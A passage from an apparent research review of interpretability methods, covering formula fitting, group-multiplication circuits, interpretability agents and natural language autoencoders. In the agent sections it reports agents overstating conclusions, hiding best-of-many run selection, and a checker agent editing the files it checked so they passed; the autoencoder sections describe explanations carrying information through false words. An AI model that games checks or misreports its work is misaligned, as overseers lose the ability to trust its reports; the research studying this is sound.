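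The paper reports a more realistic case in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 per cent accuracy. Earlier work had proposed that models might use a variable for carrying the one. The sum 27 + 64 needs a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so copying the variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not find such a variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map did. There are good reasons to doubt that the model uses it. Erasing its two directions lowered accuracy only to 98.8 per cent, which suggests that the model does not rely on them, although another path may have taken over, as in the two-path network. A stronger objection is that the same kind of map could make the supposed carry change the answer by amounts other than ten, which makes no sense as carrying.

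### A dispute about group multiplication

A dispute about small networks trained on group multiplication shows how researchers can try to settle such questions. S5, for example, is the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. A network trained on S5 receives two rearrangements, a and b, and has to name their product ab, the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing b and then a. There are 14,400 possible pairs.

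Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that these networks turn each rearrangement into a matrix and multiply the matrices. If ρ(a) is the matrix for a, the network gives each possible answer c the score

tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. The score is highest when c = ab. They found that functions built from such matrices accounted for much of the structure in the weights and outputs, and that removing those components damaged performance.

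Stander, Yu and colleagues studied similar networks in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024) and reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that sort rearrangements into *cosets*, which are equal-sized blocks of the group. One coset contains the 24 rearrangements that move the object in place 1 to place 3. A network can use cosets to find the product without multiplying matrices. The product ab moves an object from place 1 to place 3 exactly when b moves it from place 1 to some place k and a moves it from k to place 3. A neuron can check this by comparing two values of k, one from each input. Their evidence included the weights of individual neurons and interventions on the network.

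The two explanations are hard to separate because they can predict the same outputs. In the simplest matrices for S5, the entry in row 3, column 1 is 1 if the rearrangement moves an object from place 1 to place 3, and 0 otherwise, so each entry shows whether the rearrangement belongs to a particular coset. The trace counts the starting places from which ab and c move an object to the same place, which is 5 for the correct answer and at most 3 for any other. A network that made all the position checks and added up the results would produce exactly this score, so finding matrix functions in its weights and outputs would not show that it multiplied matrices.

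In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then tested the explanations by trying to turn them into proofs that a given network reaches at least a certain accuracy. The most direct proof is to run the network on all 14,400 pairs, which gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding. A correct explanation can shorten the proof by showing that many cases work the same way. If the explanation leaves out part of the computation, the proof has to allow for the worst case in that part, which lowers the guaranteed accuracy. A good explanation should therefore give a short proof that guarantees an accuracy close to the network's actual accuracy.

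Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone, so they developed a third that combines elements of both. It keeps the matrices but describes the neurons using a small set of vectors that the matrices permute, with each vector corresponding to a coset. Proofs based on this explanation ran about three times faster than checking every pair and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks trained on S5.

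The conclusion changed twice, for different reasons. Stander and colleagues examined what individual neurons did, which the match with matrix functions had not established. Wu and colleagues required an explanation to account for enough of the weights to prove the result. This test is stricter than correlation because anything left unexplained weakens the proof.

A failed proof does not refute an explanation, however. The other 55 per cent of networks may work differently, or the proof method may be too crude for them. Someone might also find a way to get better proofs from the earlier explanations. A good proof also doesn't show that an explanation is unique, since a rival explanation might support a proof that is just as short and strong.

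Scale is another obstacle. Gross and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. They found that small unexplained errors can accumulate and weaken a short proof. A large language model has far more places for such errors.

### Formulas fitted to parts of a network

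Symbolic regression can also be applied directly to the numbers inside a network. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) trained graph networks to predict the motion of simulated particles. These networks compute a list of numbers, called a message, for each pair of particles. They then predict each particle's acceleration from the sum of the messages that reach it. The researchers encouraged the networks to use as few numbers per message as possible, then ran symbolic regression on the messages. The resulting formulas matched the force laws in several of the simulations.

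The messages did not have to equal the forces. If the force on a particle has components f₁ and f₂, the network could send 2f₁ + f₂ and f₂ instead, and make identical predictions if a later layer undid the mixture. The data therefore determine the messages only up to changes that the rest of the network can reverse. Cranmer and colleagues allowed for this by testing whether the messages were linear combinations of the true forces. Limiting the size of the messages also helped, because a network that can send more numbers than it needs can encode the same force in more complicated ways.

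In the same paper, they applied the method to simulated dark matter without knowing the right formula in advance. The network estimated how dense the matter was around each clump from the properties of neighbouring clumps.

| | Network's average error | Formula's average error |
|---|---|---|
| Data like those used in training | 0.063 | 0.081 |
| Data from a range left out of training | 0.142 | 0.089 |

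The formula came from the network but predicted the unfamiliar data better than the network did. This is good evidence that the formula describes dark matter in the simulation well. It also shows that the formula does not describe the network well on that data, since their predictions must often have differed.

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) used solar system data rather than simulations in *Rediscovering Orbital Mechanics with Machine Learning*. They trained a graph network on about 30 years of the motions of the Sun, planets and larger moons, then used symbolic regression to recover Newton's law of gravitation. The network's design already included Newton's second and third laws of motion, which greatly narrowed the possibilities. As with Schmidt and Lipson's pendulums, readers could recognise the right answer. The result is better evidence about the solar system than about how an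 unrestricted network would represent gravity.

Other work aims to describe the network's own algorithm. In *Opening the AI Black Box*, Michaud and colleagues (2024) converted small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, into Python programs. Their method first simplifies the network's internal states to whole numbers or bits, then uses symbolic regression to find the rules that update them. It solved 32 of 62 tasks. A correct program is an algorithm for the task, but to show that the network uses the same algorithm, a researcher would also have to compare the program's intermediate steps with the network's.

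Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied three language models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and fitted the activations for each number with a straight-line term plus sines and cosines that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100, which together trace a kind of helix. They then replaced the real activations with values from the formula and measured how well the model could still add. A close fit to the activations might capture only detail that the model doesn't use, but if the model can still add after the replacement, the formula has captured information it can use.

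A network can also have a structure that makes such formulas easier to find. The survey by Barez and colleagues includes the Kolmogorov–Arnold network, a design for built-in interpretability that learns a separate function of one variable for each connection. A user can plot each function, replace it with a formula such as a sine or a square, and rerun the network to see how much accuracy it loses.

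A formula that describes the network should reproduce its mistakes, while one that describes the data should predict new measurements even where the network fails. Suppose a network trained only on small swings of a pendulum has learned that the force is proportional to the angle θ. A program that favours familiar physics might return sin θ, which correctly describes the pendulum but not the network. Comparing the formula with the network on large swings would reveal the difference.

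Replacing a component with its formula is a stronger test than comparing their outputs on ordinary data, but it can also miss errors when the network's output is overdetermined. In the two-path network, a researcher could replace A with the formula "always 0" and the output would stay correct for every input, because B would still copy X. The researcher would find the error only by switching off B as well.

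## Do AI agents that run their own experiments reach sounder explanations?

Interpretability agents are language models that run code on the subject model, read the results and choose the next experiment. In the studies published so far, their explanations are sometimes a little better than those of explainers that read a fixed set of examples once, but often no better, mainly because the agents choose weak tests or misread the results of strong ones. The ability to experiment ought to make their explanations sounder. In the two-path network, for example, an agent can force a unit to an unusual value to find out whether A, B or both produce the output, which ordinary inputs do not show.

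### One cycle of an agent's work

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) describe how an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 explains a small network that reads a list of letters. At each position, the network outputs the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the list c, x, a, the right outputs are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. The circuit for this task has two components, a block of neurons in the first layer and an attention head in the second, and the agent explains them one at a time.

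1. *Observe.* The agent wrote code to record the block's output for different letters. The output for "x" lay about 2.65 away from the others, which were within 0.07 of each other.
2. *Hypothesise.* It proposed that the block signals whether the current letter is "x".
3. *Design an intervention.* It planned to replace the block's output on an "x" with its output on a "c", and then do the reverse. If the hypothesis is right, the network should count as though the letter itself had changed, so c, x, a should give 0, 0, 0.
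4. *Run it.* The two swaps had effects of 0.97 and 0.99, where 1 is the full expected change.
5. *Decide.* The agent accepted the hypothesis and went on to the attention head. If the result had contradicted the hypothesis, it would have written another one with the failed one in view, for up to three rounds.

This was a good experiment because the hypothesis predicted a specific change that few rival hypotheses would also predict. The agent's answer was correct.

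### Agents against a single reading

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, on six circuits that human researchers had already explained in published work. The circuits had between eight and 64 attention heads, and the agent had to say what each component does. It could look at where a head attends, use the logit lens, which converts an internal state directly into likely output words, and patch activations, as in the swap above. In each round it wrote several hypotheses and chose experiments to distinguish between them.

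Across all its runs, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component. A second language model, GPT-5, then tried to match each explanation to one of the published descriptions for that circuit. Haklay and colleagues found that the agent did no better overall than a one-shot system, in which the agent's language model received a standard set of results and answered once.

The one-shot system received results that included patching experiments on randomly chosen pairs of prompts. The comparison therefore shows that *choosing* experiments brought no measurable gain over receiving a standard set, not that interventions are useless.

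The scoring may also have been too coarse to detect a gain. The published account of the greater-than circuit, one of the six, uses only two descriptions for twelve components. Eight attention heads find the starting year, and four blocks of neurons make larger numbers more likely. Anyone who guessed that heads move information and neurons calculate could match all twelve without running an experiment.

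Haklay and colleagues argue that such scores don't measure the quality of the research. Their agent wrote new prompts to test how widely its hypotheses applied, for instance by replacing people with "the company" and "the client", which a one-shot explainer can't do. But if better research led to more accurate explanations, some measure of those explanations should eventually improve.

The researchers tried one measure that doesn't depend on published descriptions. It tests whether the heads a system grouped together are interchangeable, since exchanging the weights of two heads that do the same job should hardly change the model's output. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. Human experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on five circuits, and random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent's average was higher than the one-shot system's on two circuits and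 lower on three, mostly by less than the variation between runs. The agent therefore had no clear advantage on this measure either, though it tests only the grouping of heads and not the wording of the explanations.

### When the published answer is the doubtful one

When an agent's findings don't match a published description, the description may be wrong. An earlier analysis of the model Pythia-160M had labelled one attention head "previous-token", but the agent's experiments did not consistently support the label. Haklay and colleagues then checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases.

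The original label described the head's role in one kind of sentence, so it may be less wrong than the figure suggests. But a reader who took "previous-token head" as a general description would be misled more often than not, and an agent would score lower for reporting the inconsistency.

### Recall or experiment?

The reverse problem is that an agent may give the published answer because it has read it. One of the six circuits completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Haklay and colleagues asked Claude, without tools, what it knew about this circuit. It listed the groups of heads, their functions, and the layer and number of each head. It included all the heads that copy the right name but wrongly added two to the group that detects repeated names. GPT-5, the judge, also knew the circuit.

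Nothing in the agent's work revealed this. Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and it mostly avoided the original paper's terms. A correct answer did not prove that Claude had discovered it, just as a language model that produces a correct equation may be remembering it from a textbook. For a less famous circuit, Claude guessed an algorithm close to the published one from the form of the task alone.

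To find out how much the experiments mattered, the researchers corrupted their results. They shuffled the numbers in each result at random and gave the system the mixture

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result.

The agent's and the one-shot system's accuracy barely changed up to about α = 0.7 and then fell substantially. A system working purely from memory would do equally well at any α, so both used the evidence they received.

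The flat stretch is harder to interpret, because much of the real pattern survives at α = 0.7. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on one name in a 15-word sentence. If the shuffle differs from prompt to prompt, the name still receives about 0.29 of the attention on average, and every other word about 0.05. A careful reader could recover the pattern from many prompts, and so could a model with a partial memory of it. The test therefore shows that the answers don't come from memory alone, but memory may still contribute to them.

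### Circuits with known answers

Khan and colleagues tested the agent on 84 small networks rather than on famous circuits. Other researchers had trained these networks to follow known programs, so the role of each of the 163 components was documented, and no model was likely to have memorized it. The agent had to give each component one of five role tags, describe what the component did, and infer the task of the whole network. Two language models scored the written answers, and the lower score counted.

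| Model behind the agent | Correct role tags | Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | Correct tasks | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen-3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The role tags are easier to guess than they look, because two of them apply only to attention heads and three only to blocks of neurons. Giving every head the most common tag for heads, and every block the most common tag for blocks, would get 104 of the 163 right, or 64 per cent, which is only slightly below Qwen's 67 per cent. The description scores are more informative. Even the best agents scored only about 0.6, where a partly correct description scores 0.5.

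Experiments did help. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage and kept each first hypothesis, the share of correctly identified tasks fell by 14 points for Gemini and 10 for Claude. It fell by only three points for GPT-5.4, which is within the variation between that model's repeated runs, and by one point for Qwen.

However, naming the right task is weak evidence that the agent has explained the circuit correctly, because the agent also sees examples of the network's inputs and outputs. Khan and colleagues told it to trust those examples if they conflicted with its account of the components, so it can name the right task even when that account is wrong.

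They also gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, with the same information but no prescribed procedure. It identified the task in 77 per cent of cases, as often as their own agent did. Yet it intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation, and in the other four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. A reader could not tell from the task descriptions alone which ones rested on an experiment.

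### Tests that a wrong explanation also passes

The agents were better at forming hypotheses than at testing them. One researcher judged, for a sample of 17 components, whether each hypothesis followed from the agent's own observations. For the three commercial models, 16 of the 17 hypotheses were fully supported. Two raters scored the planned tests from 0 to 2, where 2 meant the test would properly support or refute the hypothesis. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.71, Gemini 1.41, Claude 1.24 and Qwen 0.71. The raters agreed only moderately, so small differences in these scores mean little.

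GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but about half its code failed to run, while Claude's code nearly always ran.

In the letter-counting network, the attention head attends equally to every letter so far and averages the signals from the first component. For c, x, a, that gives (0 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1/3. One agent wrote instead that the head attends mainly to the "x" positions. If it put all its attention there, the average would be 1, which is wrong. One weak plan, which Khan and colleagues give as an example of a partial test, was to replace the head's output with its average value and check whether the fractions went wrong. They would go wrong under either description, because both make the head necessary. Printing the attention weights would have immediately shown which description was right.

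A weak test is a bigger problem when the agent keeps trying hypotheses until one passes. Khan and colleagues' agent tries up to three and moves on as soon as a test supports one. If a wrong hypothesis has a 30 per cent chance of passing a weak test, three independent attempts raise the chance of a false pass to 66 per cent. The researchers reduced this risk by telling the agent to count ambiguous results as failures. If all three hypotheses fail, the agent keeps the last one as a tentative explanation. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible to a human reviewer, because a tentative explanation otherwise looks much like a tested one.

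Haklay and colleagues required their agent to run patching experiments and try new prompts. But they let it finish whenever it determined that its hypothesis "is proved", so the same model wrote the hypothesis and determined when the evidence was sufficient.

### A circuit in a real language model

Khan and colleagues also tested three of the agents on a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers. Other researchers had published the circuit after the agents' reported training cutoff, so the agents were less likely to be recalling it. Four of its ten components were deliberate traps that looked relevant, but removing them did little harm. For some of these, the logit lens showed the right answer in their output.

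| Model behind the agent | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini wrote the best descriptions of the small artificial networks, by a narrow margin, and identified the most tasks. In the circuit from a real network, it often mistook a component that carried the answer for one that produced it. Ten components in one circuit are too few to rank the models, but they show that a model that does well on small artificial networks may not do well on a real one.

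### Do revised descriptions beat the first one?

Agents that describe single features usually revise their descriptions over several rounds, and the resulting scores should be interpreted with care. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando let an agent revise a one-shot description up to four times, then ranked the original and the revisions on seven measures. A revision ranked first for 83 per cent of features with Claude 4 Sonnet, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64 per cent with GPT-4o mini. They conclude that revision consistently improves on the one-shot description.

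But the original had to beat four revisions to come first. If all five descriptions were equally good, it would do so 20 per cent of the time, which is almost exactly the result for Claude and Gemini. With GPT-4o mini, the original came first for 37 per cent of features, so it was better than a typical revision. A fairer test would choose one final description in advance and compare it with the original on new texts, where each would win 50 per cent of the time if they were equally good.

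Some revisions improved on the one-shot description. For one feature, the one-shot description mentioned expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. All four revisions added that the text was in informal French, the main thing the feature responded to.

The agent tests a description on 12 new prompts that should activate the feature and 12 that should not. This test is strict only if the second group closely resembles the first, as Ma and colleagues' close negatives do. The agent can also change a feature's activation and watch the output, but by default this test does not affect the ranking.

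Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent to correct the faults they had found in one-shot descriptions. Its average across three scores and 27 features was 81.6 per cent, compared with 83.8 for the one-shot method. The agent fixed some errors. For example, the one-shot method had described one feature as responding to the word "on", but the agent found that the feature responded to nouns related to television. In other runs, the agent reached a correct description and then revised it into a worse one. It also seldom used its tool for changing activations, although about 15 per cent of the features they examined were best described by their effects on the output.

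The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. That is roughly 2,000 to 8,500 times the price of writing one description with a single reading, which Paulo and colleagues estimate at $200 per million descriptions. An agent may be worth the cost for a few important features, but not for labelling a whole dictionary.

### Newer models and their own measurements

These agents used models that newer ones have since overtaken. In September 2026, *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues) tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent received a concept, such as Portuguese text or real estate, and had to find which of 131,072 features of Gemma-2-9B-IT best represents it. The agent could write any texts and see which features they activated.

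The features chosen by the best agents separated texts about the concept from similar texts almost as well as those chosen by human experts, scoring 92.9 out of 100 against 98.9. The agents' features did much worse when the researchers used them to push the model's output towards the concept, scoring at most 31.5 against 57.8.

A failure to experiment doesn't fully explain the second gap. The agents had no tool for changing activations, so they could only choose features by what activates them. The experts also had a head start because some of their features came from public collections intended for steering. The gap does show that a feature can pick out a concept almost perfectly and still have little influence on what the model writes about that concept.

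Some of the agents' tests were excellent. Claude Opus 5 was looking for a feature for cats and found one with an activation of 32.9 on sentences about cats. It then tried "Copycat killer", which gave 44.0, and "Catalytic converter", which gave 24.5. The feature was responding to the letters c-a-t, so the agent rejected it.

In one run, the same model failed to find a feature for Portuguese. It wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, but then submitted a feature with an activation of 3.8 on the Portuguese sentence and 4.5 on the English one. Another agent, built on GLM-5.2, was looking for a feature for clinical symptoms. Its candidate had an activation of 70.3 on a medical history that contained no symptoms, but the agent's report dismissed this as negligible. Both agents had run the right test and obtained a result that refuted their candidate feature.

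More elaborate tools have not solved the problem so far. Barez and colleagues report no clear gains from giving interpretability agents activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

### What the final report leaves out

Readers usually see an agent's report but not its experiments. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) checked 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 by agents and ten by human researchers, by running their code. More than 90 per cent had at least one reproducibility fault, and 80 per cent had at least one coherence fault, such as a conclusion that the evidence did not support.

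Those totals sound worse than they are because the checklist was long, included faults as minor as a missing software package, and counted one failure in any of three automated checks. A narrower, more informative figure is the 23 per cent of projects that did not adequately justify their conclusions.

In one of these projects, an agent studied the circuit that completes "John gave a drink to" and concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. But its own code showed that the circuit alone kept −4.2 per cent of the model's performance, meaning it slightly favoured the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent was repeating the published conclusion from memory. In another project, removing the proposed circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components, yet the agent presented the circuit as important. A third agent calculated its main score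 on only the first 20 examples without saying so. The score was 0.66 on those examples and 0.72 on the full set, so using the subset did not inflate the result, but a reader could not have known that.

The checker was also an agent, built on Claude Code. It found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts found, and 51 more that they missed. In early runs, it sometimes edited the files it was checking to make them pass, even though its instructions forbade this, so Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access.

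Research agents in other fields show similar habits. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes an evaluation in which agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned the selection in passing or not at all, so readers didn't know how many runs each result was chosen from. The best of many runs can look good by chance, and once the evaluators removed the selection that the task did not allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

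Other agents reported the evidence against their conclusions but explained it away. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that generated artificial data, found that no model exceeded 85 per cent accuracy on it and declared the hypothesis refuted. The agent raised the right objection, that its data might be harder than real data, but dismissed it with arguments that did not address it, even though an earlier version of the data had given 100 per cent accuracy.

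The cause seems to vary by model. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments that started search agents with a wrong hypothesis. Depending on the model, the agents found less of the evidence against it, opened fewer documents containing that evidence, or read them and still answered wrongly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found that agents settled on unpromising approaches too soon, even though the researchers required a minimum period of exploration. Capable models also accept incomplete checks. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to confirm that all its experiments had finished, but based it on an incomplete list, so the program reported success with four runs missing.

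No published study appears to have counted how often interpretability agents stop at the first confirming test, or how many failed hypotheses they leave out of their reports. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system logs every prompt, score and intervention, so a researcher could make both counts by comparing the logs with the final descriptions. The researcher could then rerun the accepted hypotheses through a stricter test to see how many pass.

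## What goes wrong when the explainer is trained to score well?

An agent can raise its descriptions' scores by revising them, but its underlying language model stays the same. Training changes the model itself, over many thousands of descriptions, until it tends to write whatever scores highest. If the score rewards something other than truth, the explainer learns to produce that instead. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces the best-studied case, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which was developed at Anthropic. Most of the specific statements about a text in NLA explanations are false or unsupported. Anthropic still uses NLAs to audit its models, and other methods have confirmed some of the findings.

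### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models, both adapted from the subject model. The *verbalizer* receives one activation vector h in place of a word's vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* reads only those paragraphs and produces a vector ĥ. Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the rebuilding error.

1. *Warm start.* Plain copies of the subject model write nonsense when they receive an activation instead of a word. Anthropic therefore showed Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it to guess what a language model would be "thinking" at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to write these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the guesses.
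2. *Write.* The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each new activation.
3. *Rebuild.* The reconstructor turns each description back into a vector.
4. *Update.* The reconstructor's weights change to reduce the error. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions with low errors, while a penalty keeps its style close to that of the warm start.

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is R² applied to the rebuilt activations, so a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically got 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training. The method needs no human labels or predefined list of concepts.

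### False statements in Anthropic's own tests

The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly described a text about Korean historical records as referring to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". To measure such errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller Claude model split the explanations into claims and check each one against the corresponding text. The texts supported 64 per cent of claims about theme, 28 per cent of claims that named an entity and 24 per cent of claims about details.

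They also deleted claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim raised the rebuilding error more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting one related to the text raised the error more than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy, so the error is a poor guide to whether any single claim is true. Repetition was more useful in practice, because claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

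The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, though training might be expected to weed them out if true claims help more. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the score rewards an explanation for bringing the rebuilt vector close to the original, whether or not the explanation is true. For example, naming the wrong chronicle of the right dynasty still moves the rebuilt vector towards Korean history.

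These tests cover only claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it. Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check. Šekrst and Geld imagine an explanation with two claims, that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to rebuild the activation, in which case the second could be wrong without making the reconstruction worse.

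### How false sentences carry the right information

The rebuilding error depends on what the reconstructor does with a text, not on what the text means to a human reader. Suppose an NLA describes objects correctly, and we then swap the words "compass" and "mirror" in everything the verbalizer writes and make the reconstructor swap them back before it reads. The rebuilt vectors and the error stay the same, but the descriptions are now wrong wherever they mention a compass or a mirror. Any reversible recoding of the vocabulary would also leave the error unchanged. Only the warm start and the style penalty favour the ordinary meanings. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became gibberish while the FVE rose.

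*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that such codes can arise without anyone designing them. Dingeto trained small language models on template stories and took activations from a fixed point in each story, after the name, place and object but before the activity and final discovery. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, and later juggled and found a bead. The NLA wrote that Mia was at the market with a mirror, and later painted and found a shell. The rebuilding score was still 0.94, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto then changed each word and recorded how far the score fell.

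| Word in the explanation | Word in the story | Fall in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| shell | bead | 0.00 |

The reconstructor relied on three false words and barely on the true one. The story had not yet mentioned an activity, so "paint" cannot be a failed attempt to read one from the activation and must have carried some other information.

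Codes appeared in all five standard training runs. Dingeto also trained another reconstructor that had never seen the pair's explanations. It depended on far fewer of the coded words (8 to 23 per cent, compared with 53 to 89 per cent for the original reconstructor) but still used the true ones, so the code was a convention specific to the original pair.

The published fitness function for Schmidt and Lipson's energy laws gave every formula the same score. The rebuilding error is less flawed, because it does separate informative texts from uninformative ones. It gives the same score only to texts that lead the reconstructor to the same vector, though some of these may be true and others false. But unlike in ordinary symbolic regression, an NLA's evaluator also learns during the search. In a formula, "sin" means sine throughout the search, whereas training an NLA is more like running a search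 in which the symbols' meanings can change whenever this improves the fit. Held-out texts don't expose the problem, because the changed meanings work on them too.

### What the score measures in a released NLA

Dingeto also audited the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen-2.5-7B. Its explanations scored 0.84, and the score fell only to 0.75 when Dingeto paraphrased them, but to 0.04 when the content words were masked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise found that paraphrasing their explanations, or translating them into French, did little harm. These results are good evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording, but weaker evidence against a code like the one in the Mia story, since a paraphrase of "carrying a mirror" still mentions a mirror.

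Dingeto then replaced 1,517 specific claims with false alternatives, one at a time. Only about 2 per cent of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05. Dingeto concludes that the explanations pass the test by conveying the gist of the text, and that they often state specific facts that the activation doesn't contain.

The 2 per cent is a lower bound, because in a control the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. Changing one claim at a time can also miss information that several claims share, just as removing one unit at a time made both units of the two-path network look useless. In a small experiment on another Qwen model, replacing all the names, numbers and quotations at once lowered the FVE by 0.22, three times as much as replacing the topics and styles did. About 90 per cent of these details had no support in the text, so false details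 may together carry a lot of information.

### Does more training make the text less accurate?

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims in the explanations were unsupported or contradicted by the text. For example, one text gave the real name of the performer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation was right that the text was giving a real name, but the names it offered were Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

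When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs for three open models, an index of unsupported claims and writing faults rose along with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, so these figures don't show that a higher FVE causes more unsupported claims. The rise conflicts with the flat rate that Anthropic reported, perhaps because the models and judges were different. The explanations also became more useful, since a judge reading only the explanation got better at answering questions about details, such as who lent a book to whom.

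Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that some of this usefulness can disappear with further training. Scores on all their tests on Qwen3-8B improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, rebuilding continued to improve, but the explanations became worse at revealing when a book was written or how the model might have solved a maths problem.

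### Starting from false guesses

In July 2026, two researchers tested how much an NLA depends on Claude's initial guesses. They repeated Anthropic's procedure on Qwen2.5-7B with fewer documents and changed only the guesses.

In the first version, every guess ended with a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely within 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that never varies takes up space and carries no information about the activation. In the second version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into its guesses. Mentions of Carthage fell to 9 per cent of explanations within 100 steps and 0.6 per cent within 200. Training can therefore remove a bias that doesn't help rebuild the activation.

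In the third version, Claude had to make every statement false. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.8 rate the claims in explanations of 1,000 new texts.

| | Normal guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs rebuilt activations almost equally well, although one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Training made the false starter's claims slightly more plausible and the normal one's much less plausible.

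In the false version, Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the snippet correctly despite its instructions, and so did the trained NLA. These words may account for much of the score. An NLA that started from only the final paragraph of each guess, which deals with the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn, as in Dingeto's codes.

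The researchers write "plausible" instead of "true" because they had no ground truth for the computation inside Qwen. For example, a claim that a recipe is about dogs is wrong about the recipe. It is also very unlikely to describe what the model was doing with the recipe, but nobody can rule that out. The study also used one small model, and its best NLA made far fewer plausible claims than Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6.

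### Changing the reward or the subject model

The simplest remedy is to reward accuracy directly. Bazzani and Mossing added a judge that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they used it throughout training, the explanations made fewer false claims but became vague. One test passage was about a Korean-language event and mentioned Cornell gift cards. The ordinary NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the one trained with the judge described an academic event in a "likely university setting". Using the judge only for the last 50 steps improved accuracy with little extra vagueness.

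Lek and colleagues changed the rebuilding task because true information in an explanation doesn't always reduce the error in the usual one. Suppose an activation points east, west, north or south with equal probability, and the explanation correctly narrows this to east or west. Whichever single direction of length 1 the reconstructor guesses, the average squared error is 2, the same as without the explanation. In their Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. If the copy lies between east and north, the explanation helps by ruling out north. The share of unsupported claims fell from 84 to 72 per cent for Qwen and from 78 to 61 per cent for Gemma, still a majority in both, while the explanations were similarly useful.

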